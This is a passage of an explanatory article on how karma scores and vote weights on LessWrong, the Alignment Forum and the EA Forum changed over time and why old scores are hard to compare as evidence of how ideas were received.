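# Karma scores, votes and comment threads as evidence of how ideas were received on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

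## How the forums record votes and comments, and what reception means

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public discussion websites that have hosted much of the debate about risks from artificial intelligence since 2009. Users publish posts, other users comment underneath, and readers vote the posts and comments up or down. The net total of those votes, called the karma score, stays on display for as long as the post does. A reader today can see the score on a 2019 post, but whether it shows how readers received the post in 2019 depends partly on what the sites record and how much of it they show.

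### Three forums, two databases

LessWrong is the oldest of the three forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started it in 2009 after three years of writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting one's own errors of judgement. According to its FAQ, the site is still about human reasoning and decision-making. AI became a topic through Yudkowsky, whose essays attracted readers interested in both subjects. Anyone can open an account and vote, comment and post on almost any topic. Moderators review new users' first contributions and may reject them, and the software limits how often people can post and comment if their writing has drawn many downvotes.

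The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. AI risk is one of several causes they discuss. Ryan Carey set up the site, which has posts going back to 2014, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took it over in 2017. A year later, CEA announced a move to LessWrong's software to make the site "the main hub for content and discussion in the community", and planned to transfer the old posts, accounts and karma. According to the user manual, users need no karma to post, comment or vote, though a moderator checks each newcomer's first post for spam before it reaches the front page.

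The Alignment Forum is much more selective. It serves researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making very powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta version to 10 July 2018 and the launch to 29 October 2018. The LessWrong team built and runs the Alignment Forum, which replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site that had existed since about 2015. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the team published in 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post and comment there without review. A job in alignment research did not guarantee membership, and people usually became members only after several existing members were excited about their work. Everyone else could submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong, where a member or an administrator might promote the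 post to the Alignment Forum.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database. Every Alignment Forum post and comment automatically appears on LessWrong, but LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if they are promoted, so the same essay can have a long thread on LessWrong and a short one on the Alignment Forum. A shared post also has two karma scores. The Alignment Forum displays only its own score, while LessWrong displays both and marks the Alignment Forum's with an omega. A vote from a user with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both scores, while a vote from any other LessWrong user changes only the LessWrong score. The two scores are therefore not independent, since the smaller group of Alignment Forum voters also counts toward the LessWrong score, and a writer who cites an alignment post's karma has to say which score they mean.

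The EA Forum keeps its own database. A user with 100 karma on LessWrong can publish the same text on both sites, and later edits to the original carry over to the copy, but each version collects its own comments and votes. A reply under the EA Forum post *What's changing with the new Forum* supported separate threads because the two sites would probably differ in moderation, standards and topics. So an essay on AI risk may have three scores and two separate discussions.

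### What shows on the page, and what does not

A voter can cast a normal vote or a strong vote, and the weight of a strong vote grows with the voter's karma. The page shows the resulting score, and on LessWrong hovering over it also shows how many people voted. Since 2022 comments have also had an agreement score, which comes from a separate vote and does not affect karma or the order of comments. Replies appear beneath the comment they answer.

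A reader cannot always tell from a post's karma and vote count whether anyone downvoted it. In an example from the EA Forum's user manual, a post receives one upvote worth 1 point, three strong upvotes worth 2 points each and one downvote subtracting 1 point, so it has 6 karma from 5 votes. A post with four normal upvotes worth 1 point each, one strong upvote worth 2 points and no downvotes would also have 6 karma from 5 votes.

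If all votes had equal weight, this ambiguity would vanish. With U upvotes and D downvotes of one point each, the score would be U − D and the vote count U + D, so the number of downvotes would be half the difference between count and score. Because votes differ in weight, this formula fails on the manual's example, where it gives minus one half of a downvote. But every vote moves the score by at least one point, so a score lower than the vote count still means that at least one person voted down. A score at or above the count is possible with or without downvotes.

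Voters' names are also hidden. According to the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, even administrators do not ordinarily know who voted on what, but moderators reserve the right to check when they suspect that someone is downvoting everything a rival has written or voting from several accounts. LessWrong's moderators have a similar power. A maintainer of the FAQ said its use "happens quite rarely", after several team members have agreed that it is warranted. LessWrong's moderators can also remove a user's right to vote and reverse their past votes, so a post's score can change years later with nothing on the post to explain why.

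The page doesn't show when votes were cast either, though it does date comments. An upvote from the first afternoon and one from five years later go into the same total. A thread may also be incomplete. LessWrong users with enough karma can delete comments under their own posts, with or without a public notice, and so can moderators.

LessWrong and the EA Forum both provide some of the data that the page leaves out through a public programming interface, a web address to which anyone can send a query and get back data that a program can process. The *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* (GraphQL is the query language) includes a sample query for the fifty top posts, which returns each post's title, author, date, karma score (under the name baseScore), vote count and number of comments. The tutorial also gives examples of queries that are hard or impossible, including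 ranking posts by a formula that combines score and vote count, and finding one user's replies to another. Anyone who wants the posts with the lowest karma per vote therefore has to download the records and sort them on their own computer.

The forums store much more than that query fetches. Docs.rs' *List of all items*, which documents an outside programmer's software package for the interface, lists the fields attached to a post. These include separate scores and vote counts for the Alignment Forum, links from other posts, and the dates on which the score passed 2, 30, 45, 75, 125 and 200. Those dates would be the closest thing to a voting history. For example, a post from 2016 that passed 30 in its first week and 75 in 2021 got much of its score late. But a listed field is not necessarily public, since the list also includes the internet address from which an author posted. The list has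 no field for the number of downvotes. Older versions of the interface seem to have provided more voting data, and some analyses from 2021 and earlier separate upvotes from downvotes.

LessWrong readers can attach reactions, which are small labelled icons, to a comment. The site's current interface documentation describes an option to return the names of the users who left them.

### Four parts of reception

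"Reception" covers several things that a single score runs together. It helps to separate exposure, approval, agreement and later influence.

Exposure is the number of people who saw an item and could have voted on it. It varies enormously, partly because of choices the forums make. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week to "curate". As of January 2025, each curated post was emailed to more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened the message. A post that the moderators class as a personal blogpost does not appear in the front page's default list. The forums do measure exposure, and the field list includes views, unique views and reading time. But they do not show these figures next to the score, and at least one user who requested view counts through the EA Forum's interface got only empty values. An outsider therefore usually can't tell whether forty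 upvotes came from sixty readers or six thousand.

The karma vote is supposed to record approval. LessWrong asks users to upvote when they mean "I want to see more of this" and to downvote when they want to see less. Approval differs from agreement, which is the belief that the author's claims are true. A user may therefore upvote an essay because they want to see more like it, even if they think it is wrong.

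Later influence is harder to establish. It means that people went on to use the idea, whether by building on it, arguing against it at length, changing a research plan because of it, or just adopting its vocabulary. The forums preserve one trace of this in the list of later posts and comments that link to a given page. The length of the list can overstate influence, so the entries need to be read as well as counted. LessWrong's own FAQ has more than forty entries in its list, but over half are the site's regular welcome threads, which routinely point newcomers to the FAQ.

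Exposure, approval, agreement and influence can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose a little-known researcher posts an argument on a holiday weekend that a popular test for deception in AI systems cannot work. About eighty people open the post. Twenty-five vote, nearly all of them up, because the reasoning is careful and the author states what would prove it wrong. Most of these voters still think the conclusion is false, and they give a high agreement score to a comment that says so. Four years later, two research groups design a new test around the objection, and dozens of posts link back to it. The post had low exposure and agreement but high approval and influence, and its page shows 60 karma from 25 votes.

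In the same month, a famous author posts a short restatement of something nearly everyone on the site already believes. This post also gets 60 karma from 25 votes. About 3,000 people read it, agreement is nearly total, and nobody mentions it again.

### From a high score to an accepted idea

The forums' builders gave readers some encouragement to treat votes as judgements of quality. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum counted "distributed rating of quality (i.e. “peer review”)" among the advantages of a forum over journals and conferences, and CEA expected that placing top-rated posts higher would help readers find the best material quickly. Neither claimed that a high score means the readers believed the post. That further step is easy to take all the same, usually in a sentence such as "this post got 150 karma in 2019, so the community accepted its argument". Spelled out, the step rests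 on premises like these:

1. Points have a constant meaning. A score of 150 stands for the same amount of favour whenever, and on whichever of the forums, a post received it.
2. The votes date from the time. The total on the page today is, near enough, the total that readers gave the post when it was new.
3. Approval is agreement. People who voted the post up did so because they thought its claim was true.
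4. Popularity marks lasting value. The posts that readers liked at the time are the ones whose ideas proved sound or useful.
5. The voters stand for the community. Those who voted, weighted as the software weights them, hold roughly the views of the larger group that the sentence is about.
6. The votes are independent and sincere. Each voter judged the post on its own merits, without following the score already on display and without trying to push a ranking or a person up or down.

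A more modest conclusion needs fewer of these assumptions. To say only that the people who voted on a post mostly liked it, one needs sincere votes and very little else. To say that readers in 2019 liked it better than another post, one also needs points that are worth the same on both posts, votes cast in 2019, and some knowledge or assumption about how many people saw each post. Saying that the community accepted an idea is a claim about agreement, and it covers everyone who never voted. Lasting value is a separate matter, because an idea can win general acceptance and turn out to be worthless. A writer who uses old scores to decide which posts belong in a history of the field is making a claim about which ideas were worthwhile, as well as about what people thought in 2019.

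## How the meaning of a karma point changed

In 2012, a score of 20 on a LessWrong post meant that the post had twenty more upvotes than downvotes. By 2019, three votes could produce the same score, with 6 points from the author's automatic vote and 6 and 8 points from two readers. The rules for turning votes into points changed several times between those years. A programmer who built a tool for ranking users' old contributions wanted to allow for the changes but couldn't find a complete timeline.

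### One vote, one point

LessWrong began in 2009 on a modified copy of Reddit's code, and every vote changed a score by one point. For the first few weeks, the software also cast an upvote on the author's behalf, so a comment that no reader had voted on had a score of 1 and added one point to its author's user karma. In March 2009, a user called botogol asked in the thread under *Posting now enabled* why each new comment seemed to earn a point, and another user explained that the vote was botogol's own.

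That ended on 8 April 2009, when Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Zero-based karma coming through* that new posts and comments would start at zero and that authors could no longer vote for themselves. The change applied only to future items. The developer wmoore wrote in the thread that correcting old ones was feasible but probably not worth the effort. So a comment with 1 point may have had no votes from readers if it was posted in March 2009, but had at least one if it was posted that May. Kaj Sotala, an early user, liked the change but expected to need some time to stop thinking of a comment at 0 as bad.

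At about the same time, the developers limited downvotes to keep people from registering an account and voting everything down. At first a user could cast only as many downvotes as they had points of user karma. This stopped some users who were voting in good faith, so the developers raised the limit to four times user karma. Upvotes had no limit. A user named SarahNibs worried that people who read a lot but rarely wrote would conclude that nobody wanted to know when they thought something was poor unless they contributed comments.

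Because of the limit, a reader with no karma could upvote any post but not downvote it, so scores from that period include the approval of silent readers but not their disapproval. It is hard to say how much this raised scores. Vladimir Nesov, another early user, guessed that most people cast far fewer downvotes than the rule allowed. If he was right, the limit mainly affected newcomers and people who never commented, though a few active users reported reaching it.

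### What a vote gave the author

A vote changes both the score displayed on an item and its author's user karma. On early LessWrong, each vote changed both by the same amount. The developers then made each vote on a post raise or lower its author's karma by ten points, while the displayed score still moved by one. The version of this rule that lasted applied only to posts in Main, the section for more polished essays. Votes on comments and on other posts changed the author's karma by one point.

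A Main post and a comment that each had twenty upvotes and no downvotes both displayed a score of 20, but the post gave its author 200 points of user karma and the comment gave 20. Because the downvote limit was four times user karma, each upvote on a Main post also raised its author's limit by forty downvotes, and each downvote lowered it by forty. The link between karma and the downvote limit bothered some people even on comments. One user pointed out that downvoting a bad comment took four downvotes from its author, who might have used them on four other bad comments.

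The argument for the credit was that a post takes more work than a comment. When it was introduced, one user objected that ten was too much and suggested two or three, because more people read posts than comments and so posts already got more votes. Years later, in a discussion of the same rule on the EA Forum, one participant suspected that it had discouraged people from posting, because an author could lose a lot of karma from a few downvotes on a post.

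None of this affected the score a reader saw on a post. On the old site, a Main post at 40 and a Discussion post at 40 had the same net number of votes. The tenfold credit began to affect displayed scores only when LessWrong made the strength of a vote depend on the voter's karma.

### Weighted votes on the rebuilt site

A new team opened a rebuilt LessWrong in 2017, where votes from users with more karma were worth more. Voters could not choose to cast a weaker vote. A user whose vote was worth 4 points complained in *Upvote downvote amounts* that taking 4 points off a comment "feels like a huge slap in the face", especially if the comment had 4 points or fewer. Other users at the time mentioned votes worth 5 and 6 points.

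Readers noticed that a karma score no longer corresponded to a number of voters. One early tester wrote that a 7 had always made them think of seven people upvoting, and that on the new site they had to convert every score back into a number of people. The tester proposed rescaling the display so that a 10 would mean, on average, ten upvoters. Another suggestion was to display the number of upvotes and use karma only to sort the page.

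At first the new site ignored karma from the old one, so a newcomer who had joined in the beta could have a stronger vote than someone who had written for LessWrong since 2009 but had not taken part in it. The team corrected this by importing the old karma, still counting ten points for each vote on a Main post. Because user karma determines vote strength, the tenfold credit began to influence scores across the site. Under LessWrong's current vote strengths, someone whose only contribution was one Main post with a score of 100 would have 1,000 user karma, a normal vote of 2 and a strong vote of 6. If the same post had appeared in Discussion, its author would have 100 user karma, a normal vote of 1 and a strong vote of 3.

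### Strong votes and automatic votes

In June 2018 LessWrong introduced two strengths of vote. Clicking the button cast a normal vote, worth 2 points for most long-standing users. Holding it down cast a strong vote, worth between 4 and 12 points for the same users. An established user's normal vote now added fewer points than their vote had a month earlier, while their strong vote added more. The team could not stop people from casting a strong vote every time, but hoped that good faith and the small nuisance of holding the button would lead them to reserve strong votes for things they felt were important.

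Nobody outside the sites can see how often people use strong votes. One commenter on LessWrong's *Vote Strength* page went through six weeks of their own votes and estimated that they had voted strongly on fewer than 2% of comments but on between 5% and 25% of posts. Another commenter there said they had started using strong upvotes more often and thought it a bad habit. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but if many users vote as the first commenter does, 50 points on a post come from fewer readers than 50 points on a comment.

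The rebuilt site had also brought back the author's automatic vote, which became a strong vote when strong votes were introduced. A new comment by someone with 10,000 user karma then started at 9 points, and a newcomer's started at 1. Since most comments get few votes, one user objected that a typical comment's score now depended more on who had written it than on what anyone else thought of it. The team soon made the automatic vote on comments a normal vote but kept it strong on posts, according to *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018). After that, a comment by the author with 10,000 user karma started at 2 points and a post at 9.

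These self-votes are defaults, and authors can remove or strengthen them. On the new site, a self-vote raises the displayed score but not the author's user karma, while in March 2009 it raised both. A self-vote makes little difference to a score of 300, but one from an author with high karma could account for most of a score of 12.

The team also considered separating the displayed score from the author's credit again. In the thread under that update, one team member suggested a rule under which a downvote would lower a comment's score by the normal amount but lower its author's user karma by two or three times as much. The argument was that people hesitate to downvote, so users could gain karma, and with it voting power, simply by posting a lot. One user objected that the rule would put off nervous newcomers. Others offered alternatives, such as not counting downvotes against people whose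 user karma was below a threshold.

The most recent change to vote strengths was small. From June 2018, a normal vote from a user with at least 25,000 karma was worth 3 points. In February 2020 LessWrong removed that level, and since then a normal vote has been worth at most 2.

### The EA Forum follows

The first EA Forum worked like the old LessWrong and, according to its code repository, ran on a copy of LessWrong's software. Each vote changed a score by one point, and a post added ten times its displayed score to its author's karma.

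When CEA announced in 2018 that the EA Forum would move to the new LessWrong software, it published LessWrong's full scale of vote strengths, including the 3-point normal vote. It noted that no EA Forum user yet had enough karma for a normal vote above 2 points or a strong vote above 8. The new site replaced the old one in November 2018, so the EA Forum went straight from one-point votes to normal and strong votes, skipping the months in which LessWrong users had a single heavy vote. The removal of the 3-point vote in 2020 made no difference on the EA Forum, because nobody there had the required 25,000 karma, according to a commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* who had read LessWrong's code.

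CEA carried over the tenfold credit but later removed it and recalculated the user karma of people who had posted before November 2018. Losing the credit could weaken an author's future votes. For example, if someone's old posts had displayed scores totaling 300 and their comments had earned another 500 points, they had 3,500 user karma with the credit, which gave them a normal vote of 2 and a strong vote of 7. Without it they had 800, which gave them a normal vote of 1 and a strong vote of 5.

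The rules of LessWrong and the EA Forum stayed similar for several years because the two sites ran nearly the same software. According to a comment under *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, the EA Forum ran on a regularly synchronised copy of LessWrong's code until 2021, when the two teams moved to a shared codebase.

In June 2025 the EA Forum stopped including neutral votes in its vote count. These came from users who reacted to a comment, for instance by marking agreement, without voting on its karma. Until then, a comment could show 1 karma from 3 votes without any downvotes, and users took such figures as a sign of disapproval. The rule that a score below the vote count proves that somebody downvoted is therefore unreliable for EA Forum counts recorded while neutral votes were still included.

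LessWrong converted its software to a new framework in 2025. Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* that the EA Forum was moving to a new codebase of its own. The announcement covers page design, hosting and maintenance, and mentions no change to vote strengths. But a change on one site no longer has to apply to the other, so anyone comparing scores from after 2026 will need to check both sites' voting rules.

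### Current vote strengths

LessWrong last edited its list of vote strengths in April 2024, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same values. They are also consistent with Howard (2025), who reported in *Poll* having a normal vote worth 2 points and a strong vote worth 6.

| Voter's user karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
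| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

For most of the scale, each extra point on a strong vote requires about twice as much user karma as the one before. The designers tried a logarithmic scale, but it didn't have the effect they wanted, so they picked thresholds that felt right to them.

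A user with fewer than 10 karma points casts a strong vote worth no more than a normal one. At 1,000 points, a user's normal vote doubles to 2 points, so they can no longer give a comment exactly one. One LessWrong user in this position disliked being able to give only 2 or 6 points when some comments seemed to deserve 1 or 4.

A vote seems to keep the weight it had when the voter cast it. Users who have gained karma can cancel an old vote and cast it again at their new strength, which would be pointless if the software updated old votes automatically. So scores can drift upwards even under fixed rules, because a person who likes two posts equally may give 3 points to the one they read in their first year and 7 to the one they read in their fifth.

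### The same twenty readers

An invented example shows how much a post's score depends on the voting rules. Twenty people upvote a post and nobody downvotes it. Eight are newcomers with 50 user karma each, ten are regulars with 2,000 each, and two are veterans with 30,000 each. The author also has 2,000. Where strong votes exist, the last column gives the score if five of the twenty voters (one newcomer, three regulars and one veteran) use them. All the scores include the author's automatic vote, if there is one.

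| LessWrong rules | All twenty vote normally | Five vote strongly |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 21 | – |
| April 2009 to 2017 | 20 | – |
| 2017 to June 2018 | about 72 | – |
| June 2018 to February 2020 | 40 | 60 |
| Since February 2020 | 38 | 59 |

The third row is an estimate. It assumes that a vote was worth 2 points from each newcomer, 4 from each regular and the author, and 6 from each veteran, which roughly matches the strengths users mentioned at the time. The other rows follow from the rules. In the last row, for example, normal votes add 8 points from the newcomers, 20 from the regulars and 4 from the veterans, and the author's strong vote adds 6.

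So the same approval from the same people could produce 20 points or 72. The highest figure was possible for less than a year, and anyone ranking posts by score could easily mistake the higher scores from that period for a burst of enthusiasm. On the EA Forum, which switched directly from the old system to the new one in November 2018, this group's votes would have been worth 20 points before the change and about 40 after it, or about 60 with five strong votes.

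No single divisor, such as two or three, converts every modern score into old points. Twenty newcomers voting normally would contribute 20 points under both the old and current rules, while twenty regulars voting strongly would now contribute 120. The right divisor depends on who voted and how many of them voted strongly, and the sites publish neither.

The vote count is the best displayed figure for comparing the size of a response across rule changes. Excluding the author's own vote, it is 20 in every row of the table. LessWrong began showing it in mid-2018. However, it doesn't show how many votes were downvotes, and on the EA Forum it is also affected by the problem with neutral votes.

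### Did the sites convert old votes?

All of this assumes that a vote from 2012 is still worth one point, but LessWrong planned to change that. Soon after introducing strong votes in 2018, the team announced that it would apply the new strengths to old votes once it was satisfied with the balance, so that old posts would not have "weirdly low karma scores". Every old upvote would become a normal vote worth 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on the voter's karma at the time of conversion. Voters could then make an old vote strong if they thought the post deserved it. One user had asked for nearly the opposite, a freeze on the scores of everything imported from the old site, so that opinionated readers of the archive could not gradually obscure how posts were first received.

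The announcement shows that the team planned to convert old votes on LessWrong, but the later lists of vote strengths do not show whether it did. In the example above, conversion in 2018 would have raised the old score from 20 to 34. It would also have weighted each old vote by the voter's karma in 2018 instead of their karma when they voted. If someone voted in 2010 as a newcomer with 5 points and had 2,000 by 2018, that early vote would have doubled because of what they wrote afterwards.

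Public data could show whether the LessWrong team converted old votes to the new weights. When every vote was worth one point, a post's score could not exceed its vote count. An old post whose score is now above its count must therefore have at least one vote worth more than a point, either because the team converted an old vote or because a later visitor cast a heavier one. Both are likely on a famous essay, but later visitors can't explain many such scores among the thousands of obscure posts from 2011 that hardly anyone has opened since. If most of those posts have scores above their counts, the team converted the votes; otherwise, it probably did not. LessWrong's public interface returns both numbers, so a programmer could run this test in an afternoon.

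A commenter under *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* wrote that, as far as they knew, the EA Forum had never re-weighted its old votes. They pointed to the many old comments with scores like 13 from 13 votes, which they could not recall seeing on newer comments. This evidence is good, though informal, because re-weighting would have doubled the vote of everyone with at least 1,000 user karma. Exact matches between score and vote count would then have survived mainly where no such user had voted.

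The same commenter had a post from 2015 that they recalled staying at around 10 points for most of its life. It then rose to 59 in the couple of years after the new system arrived. They didn't remember it drawing much interest when it was new. If the old votes were never converted, about 10 of those points came from votes worth one point each, and most of the other 49 came from later readers whose votes could be worth several.

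## Comparing scores from different years

A 2015 EA Forum post rose from about 10 points to 59, with most of its points coming years after it was published. Its score now makes it look like one of that year's successes. Its author thinks the score rose because later posts kept linking to it.

Three things make scores from different years hard to compare: more people may vote on each post than before, each vote may be worth more points, and old posts can still receive votes. The first two give new posts an advantage over old ones that readers liked just as much, which is what forum users usually mean by karma inflation. Late votes help old posts, but only those that people still find.

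### Where the extra points come from

A score is the number of votes multiplied by the average points per vote, with downvotes counting as negative. If someone recorded a post's earlier score and vote count, readers can therefore separate the effect of additional votes from the effect of heavier ones. A user recorded these figures for an EA Forum post from 2014. In 2019 it had 70 points from 69 votes, and by about 2022 it had 179 points from 125 votes. The 56 new votes added 109 points, or nearly 2 points each. If they had averaged one point each, like the early ones, the post would have had about 126 points. So roughly half of the increase came from the number of new votes and half from their greater weight. About 60% of the score dates from at least five years after publication.

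More voters do not necessarily raise scores, because their votes may be spread over more posts. Reddit, whose code LessWrong first ran on, is an example. In *Is reddit experiencing "upvote inflation"?*, Olson (2014) adjusted old scores upwards because upvotes had been much harder to collect in 2008. But the site's total stopped growing in 2013, at about 8 million upvotes a day, while users kept posting more links. Olson expected a growing share of posts to get no attention at all.

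On the EA Forum, the highest scores rose with the readership. According to *Sort forum posts by*, a 2022 proposal for a new way of ranking old posts, 32 of the forum's 50 highest-scoring posts were then less than a year old, and the top three had all appeared within the past month. Vote weights also contributed. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a recent post by William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had more than 500 points from only 250 voters.

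The average vote weight rises as regular users gain karma, though it can fall if enough newcomers arrive. Another commenter suggested automatically updating old votes to match each user's current vote strength. Several people then tried to work out whether the forum's computers could handle the updates, since strengthening one user's votes would give other users more karma, which might strengthen their votes too. They mostly concluded that this was feasible. A harder question was whether old votes deserved the extra weight. Early votes should count for more if high karma shows that a user had good judgement all along, but there is less reason to change them if the user developed that judgement while using the forum.

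Posts that are easier to find get more late votes. On the original EA Forum, popular posts became hard to find after a while. The new site let people sort all posts by score and recommended popular older posts that they had not yet read. Both features send readers to posts that already have high scores, so late votes probably widen the score gap between well-known and obscure old posts from the same week.

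### Activity rose and fell

The number of people voting has gone down as well as up, although the word "inflation" suggests a steady rise. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* (2017) reports 52.2 million pageviews over almost the whole life of the old site, with a general decline from early 2012. Traffic rose slightly at the end of that period, after an effort to revive the site began in November 2016.

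That decline seems to have had little effect on the average score. While it was under way, a LessWrong user tabulated posts in the Discussion section and found that the number of posts and the total karma given each month were falling, but karma per post stayed fairly steady. The user left out posts with a score of zero or less, so a rise in unpopular posts would not have shown up. The figures still suggest that posts and votes fell at about the same rate, so a score of 30 could rank about as high among its month's posts as it would have before the decline.

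The average score rose sharply when LessWrong changed its software. In 2018 a member of the LessWrong team said the rise in the site's own karma graph was mostly inflation caused by the new voting system. Another user had charted the ratio of karma to comments and found an abrupt jump, and the team member recommended using vote counts instead of scores.

The EA Forum later went through a similar cycle. Its interim lead wrote in *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) that usage had fallen steadily since early 2023. Monthly users fell 35%, from a peak of 5,509 in November 2022 to 3,561 two years later, then levelled off in early 2025. Counting from the peak exaggerates the trend somewhat, but a post from late 2024 clearly had fewer potential voters than one from late 2022, so comparing their raw scores probably favours the older post.

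Audiences also change within a year. *Effective Altruism Forum web traffic from Google* shows a sharp rise in December 2014 and December 2015, the month when many people decide where to donate. A post on charities from either December did not have the same chance of being read as one from the following spring, even though each vote was worth one point at both times.

### The 2021 analysis of EA Forum posts

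In 2021 an EA Forum user tried to correct for all this with public data. The user wondered whether old posts had low scores because readers got little out of them or because there were fewer readers, and queried the forum's interface for every post since 2014. The interface returned at most 5,000 posts, but the forum had only about that many, so the analysis probably missed only a few.

The user calculated the mean score of each month's posts. It rose steadily from 2014, then roughly levelled off in the two years before March 2021, when the data end. More than three times as many posts were published in 2020 as in 2018, which the user thought might partly explain why the mean had stopped rising. A commenter linked a sharp increase around December 2018 to the introduction of weighted votes the month before.

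To rank the posts, the user divided each score by the mean for its month of publication. A post with 60 points from a month with a mean of 20 got a 3, as did a post with 150 points from a month with a mean of 50. The top fifteen looked much like the list by raw score, but with some older posts. A post from 2014 came first, and posts from 2015 came 11th, 12th and 13th. Most of the others were from 2020 and 2021. The user concluded that as the forum grew, it was getting "more really good and more really unremarkable posts".

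That may be right, but a list like this would favour busy years even if post quality had never changed. A year with three times as many posts has three times as many chances to produce an exceptional one. Unremarkable posts also lower the mean, which raises the adjusted score of everything else published that month.

Commenters found other problems. One noted that scores might be more spread out in some months than in others, which would make standard deviations from the mean more informative than a ratio. Another objected that the method adjusts for activity in the month when a post appeared but counts votes from every month since, so an old post with a second wave of votes ranks too high. A third thought the method didn't correct enough for how much easier it had become to find old posts by their scores.

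The post that rose from 10 points to 59 is a good test of the objection about late votes. It was the second-highest post from 2015 on the list, which put it 12th overall, but with 10 points its adjusted score would have been about a sixth as high. By this measure it was one of the fifteen best-received posts in the forum's history, although its author remembered it as unremarkable at the time.

The EA Forum later adopted nearly the same formula. In 2022, *Sort forum posts by* prompted the forum's developers to add an option to sort posts by "inflation-adjusted karma", which is the score divided by roughly the average for the month. A user who asked about late votes was told that the formula considered only the date of the post, so a post that had stayed a classic for longer than its peers would rank highly. Another user complained that the correction was too weak, since four of the top ten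 or so posts were about three months old or newer. They suggested dividing by the average of each month's best posts, which many minor announcements would not affect.

### Four corrections and one set of posts

The main proposals compare a post with others from the same month, or with the karma voters were giving out at the time. Let s be a post's current score and m the mean score of the n posts published in the same month.

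- **Ratio to the monthly mean:** s / m.
- **Standard deviations from the mean:** (s − m) / d, where d is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that month's scores are spread.
- **Percentile within the month:** 100 × L / (n − 1), where L is the number of posts from that month with a lower score.
- **Share of monthly karma:** k₁/K₁ + k₂/K₂ + …, where k₁ is the number of points the post received in the first month, K₁ is the number that voters gave to all posts in that month, and so on for every later month.

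The last formula comes from *Sort forum posts by*, which compared each month's karma to a pie divided among posts. It is the only one of the four that uses the date of the votes as well as the date of the post. It also handles heavier votes well, because a general increase in vote strength raises both a post's karma and the month's total.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that of five posts from March 2015, post A now has 60 points and the others have 20, 10, 6 and 4. Of ten posts from March 2018, post B has 70 points, three have 40 each and six have 35 each. Of ten posts from March 2021, post C has 150 points, post D has 130, and the rest have 120, 50, 40, 30, 30, 20, 20 and 10.

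Every post except A received all its votes in the month it appeared. A got 6 points in March 2015 and the other 54 in March 2021, when a popular essay linked to it. The table gives each post's result under each method, with its rank among the four.

| Post | Raw score | Ratio to mean | Standard deviations | Percentile | Share of monthly karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (4th) | 3.00 (1st) | 1.93 (2nd) | 100 (joint 1st) | 21.3% (2nd) |
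| B | 70 (3rd) | 1.75 (4th) | 2.93 (1st) | 100 (joint 1st) | 17.5% (4th) |
| C | 150 (1st) | 2.50 (2nd) | 1.81 (3rd) | 100 (joint 1st) | 22.9% (1st) |
| D | 130 (2nd) | 2.17 (3rd) | 1.41 (4th) | 89 (4th) | 19.9% (3rd) |

No two columns give the same order. B comes last by ratio, because its score is less than twice the mean for its month, but first by standard deviations, because the other posts from March 2018 all had nearly the same score and B scored well above them. D and the post with 120 points also scored high in March 2021, which made that month's scores more spread out and C less unusual.

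Standard deviations are also a problem in months with few posts. In a month with n posts, no post can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. The limit is 2 for the five posts of March 2015 and 3 for the ten of March 2018, so A could never have matched B, however many votes it got. Applying this method to a forum's first months, when few people were posting, will underrate the best posts.

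The percentile avoids the problem with spread by ignoring the distances between scores. One extraordinary post can't easily distort the result, but a post that beat its nearest rival by one point ranks the same as one that won by 200. The percentile is nearly useless for listing the best posts of all time, since every month has a post at 100.

Post A is the most troubling case. It ranks first of the four by ratio, but when it was new it had 6 points, below the mean of 9.2 for its month, so readers in 2015 liked it less than the average post. It ranks first because the ratio divides a total that includes later, heavier votes by the low scores typical of 2015.

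The share of monthly karma reduces this error by comparing the 54 late points with the 654 that voters gave out in March 2021, but A still comes second. The method's inventor wanted to find posts of enduring value that new readers had missed, and a post that gets votes in two different years is a reasonable candidate. To measure how readers received the posts when they appeared, one would count only the first month's share, which puts A last with 13%.

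Shares also give a lot of weight to votes from quiet months. Ten points would have been over a fifth of the karma given in March 2015, but only about 1.5% in March 2021. On LessWrong in 2016, a few regulars voting on old posts could have had a similar effect.

The calculation requires the date of every vote, which the sites do not publish. Outsiders could do a rough version if they could get the stored dates on which a post passed 30, 45 or 75 points.

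All four methods assume that the typical post was equally good in every period. If the average post got worse as a forum grew, good recent posts will look better than they should, and no calculation with scores alone can detect this. Dividing votes by readers would avoid part of the problem, and LessWrong's team experimented with karma per view but found it hard to present well. Someone with access to the viewing figures argued against showing them on either forum, saying that views were a poor sign of quality in their experience and that authors would start writing to get more of them.

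### Two famous critiques, ten years apart

Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote this long critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the institute's case for its work seemed wrong and poorly argued, and that withholding money from it was probably better for its mission than donating. He also objected that it had neglected the difference between AI that acts on its own and AI that only gives people information, like a route planner.

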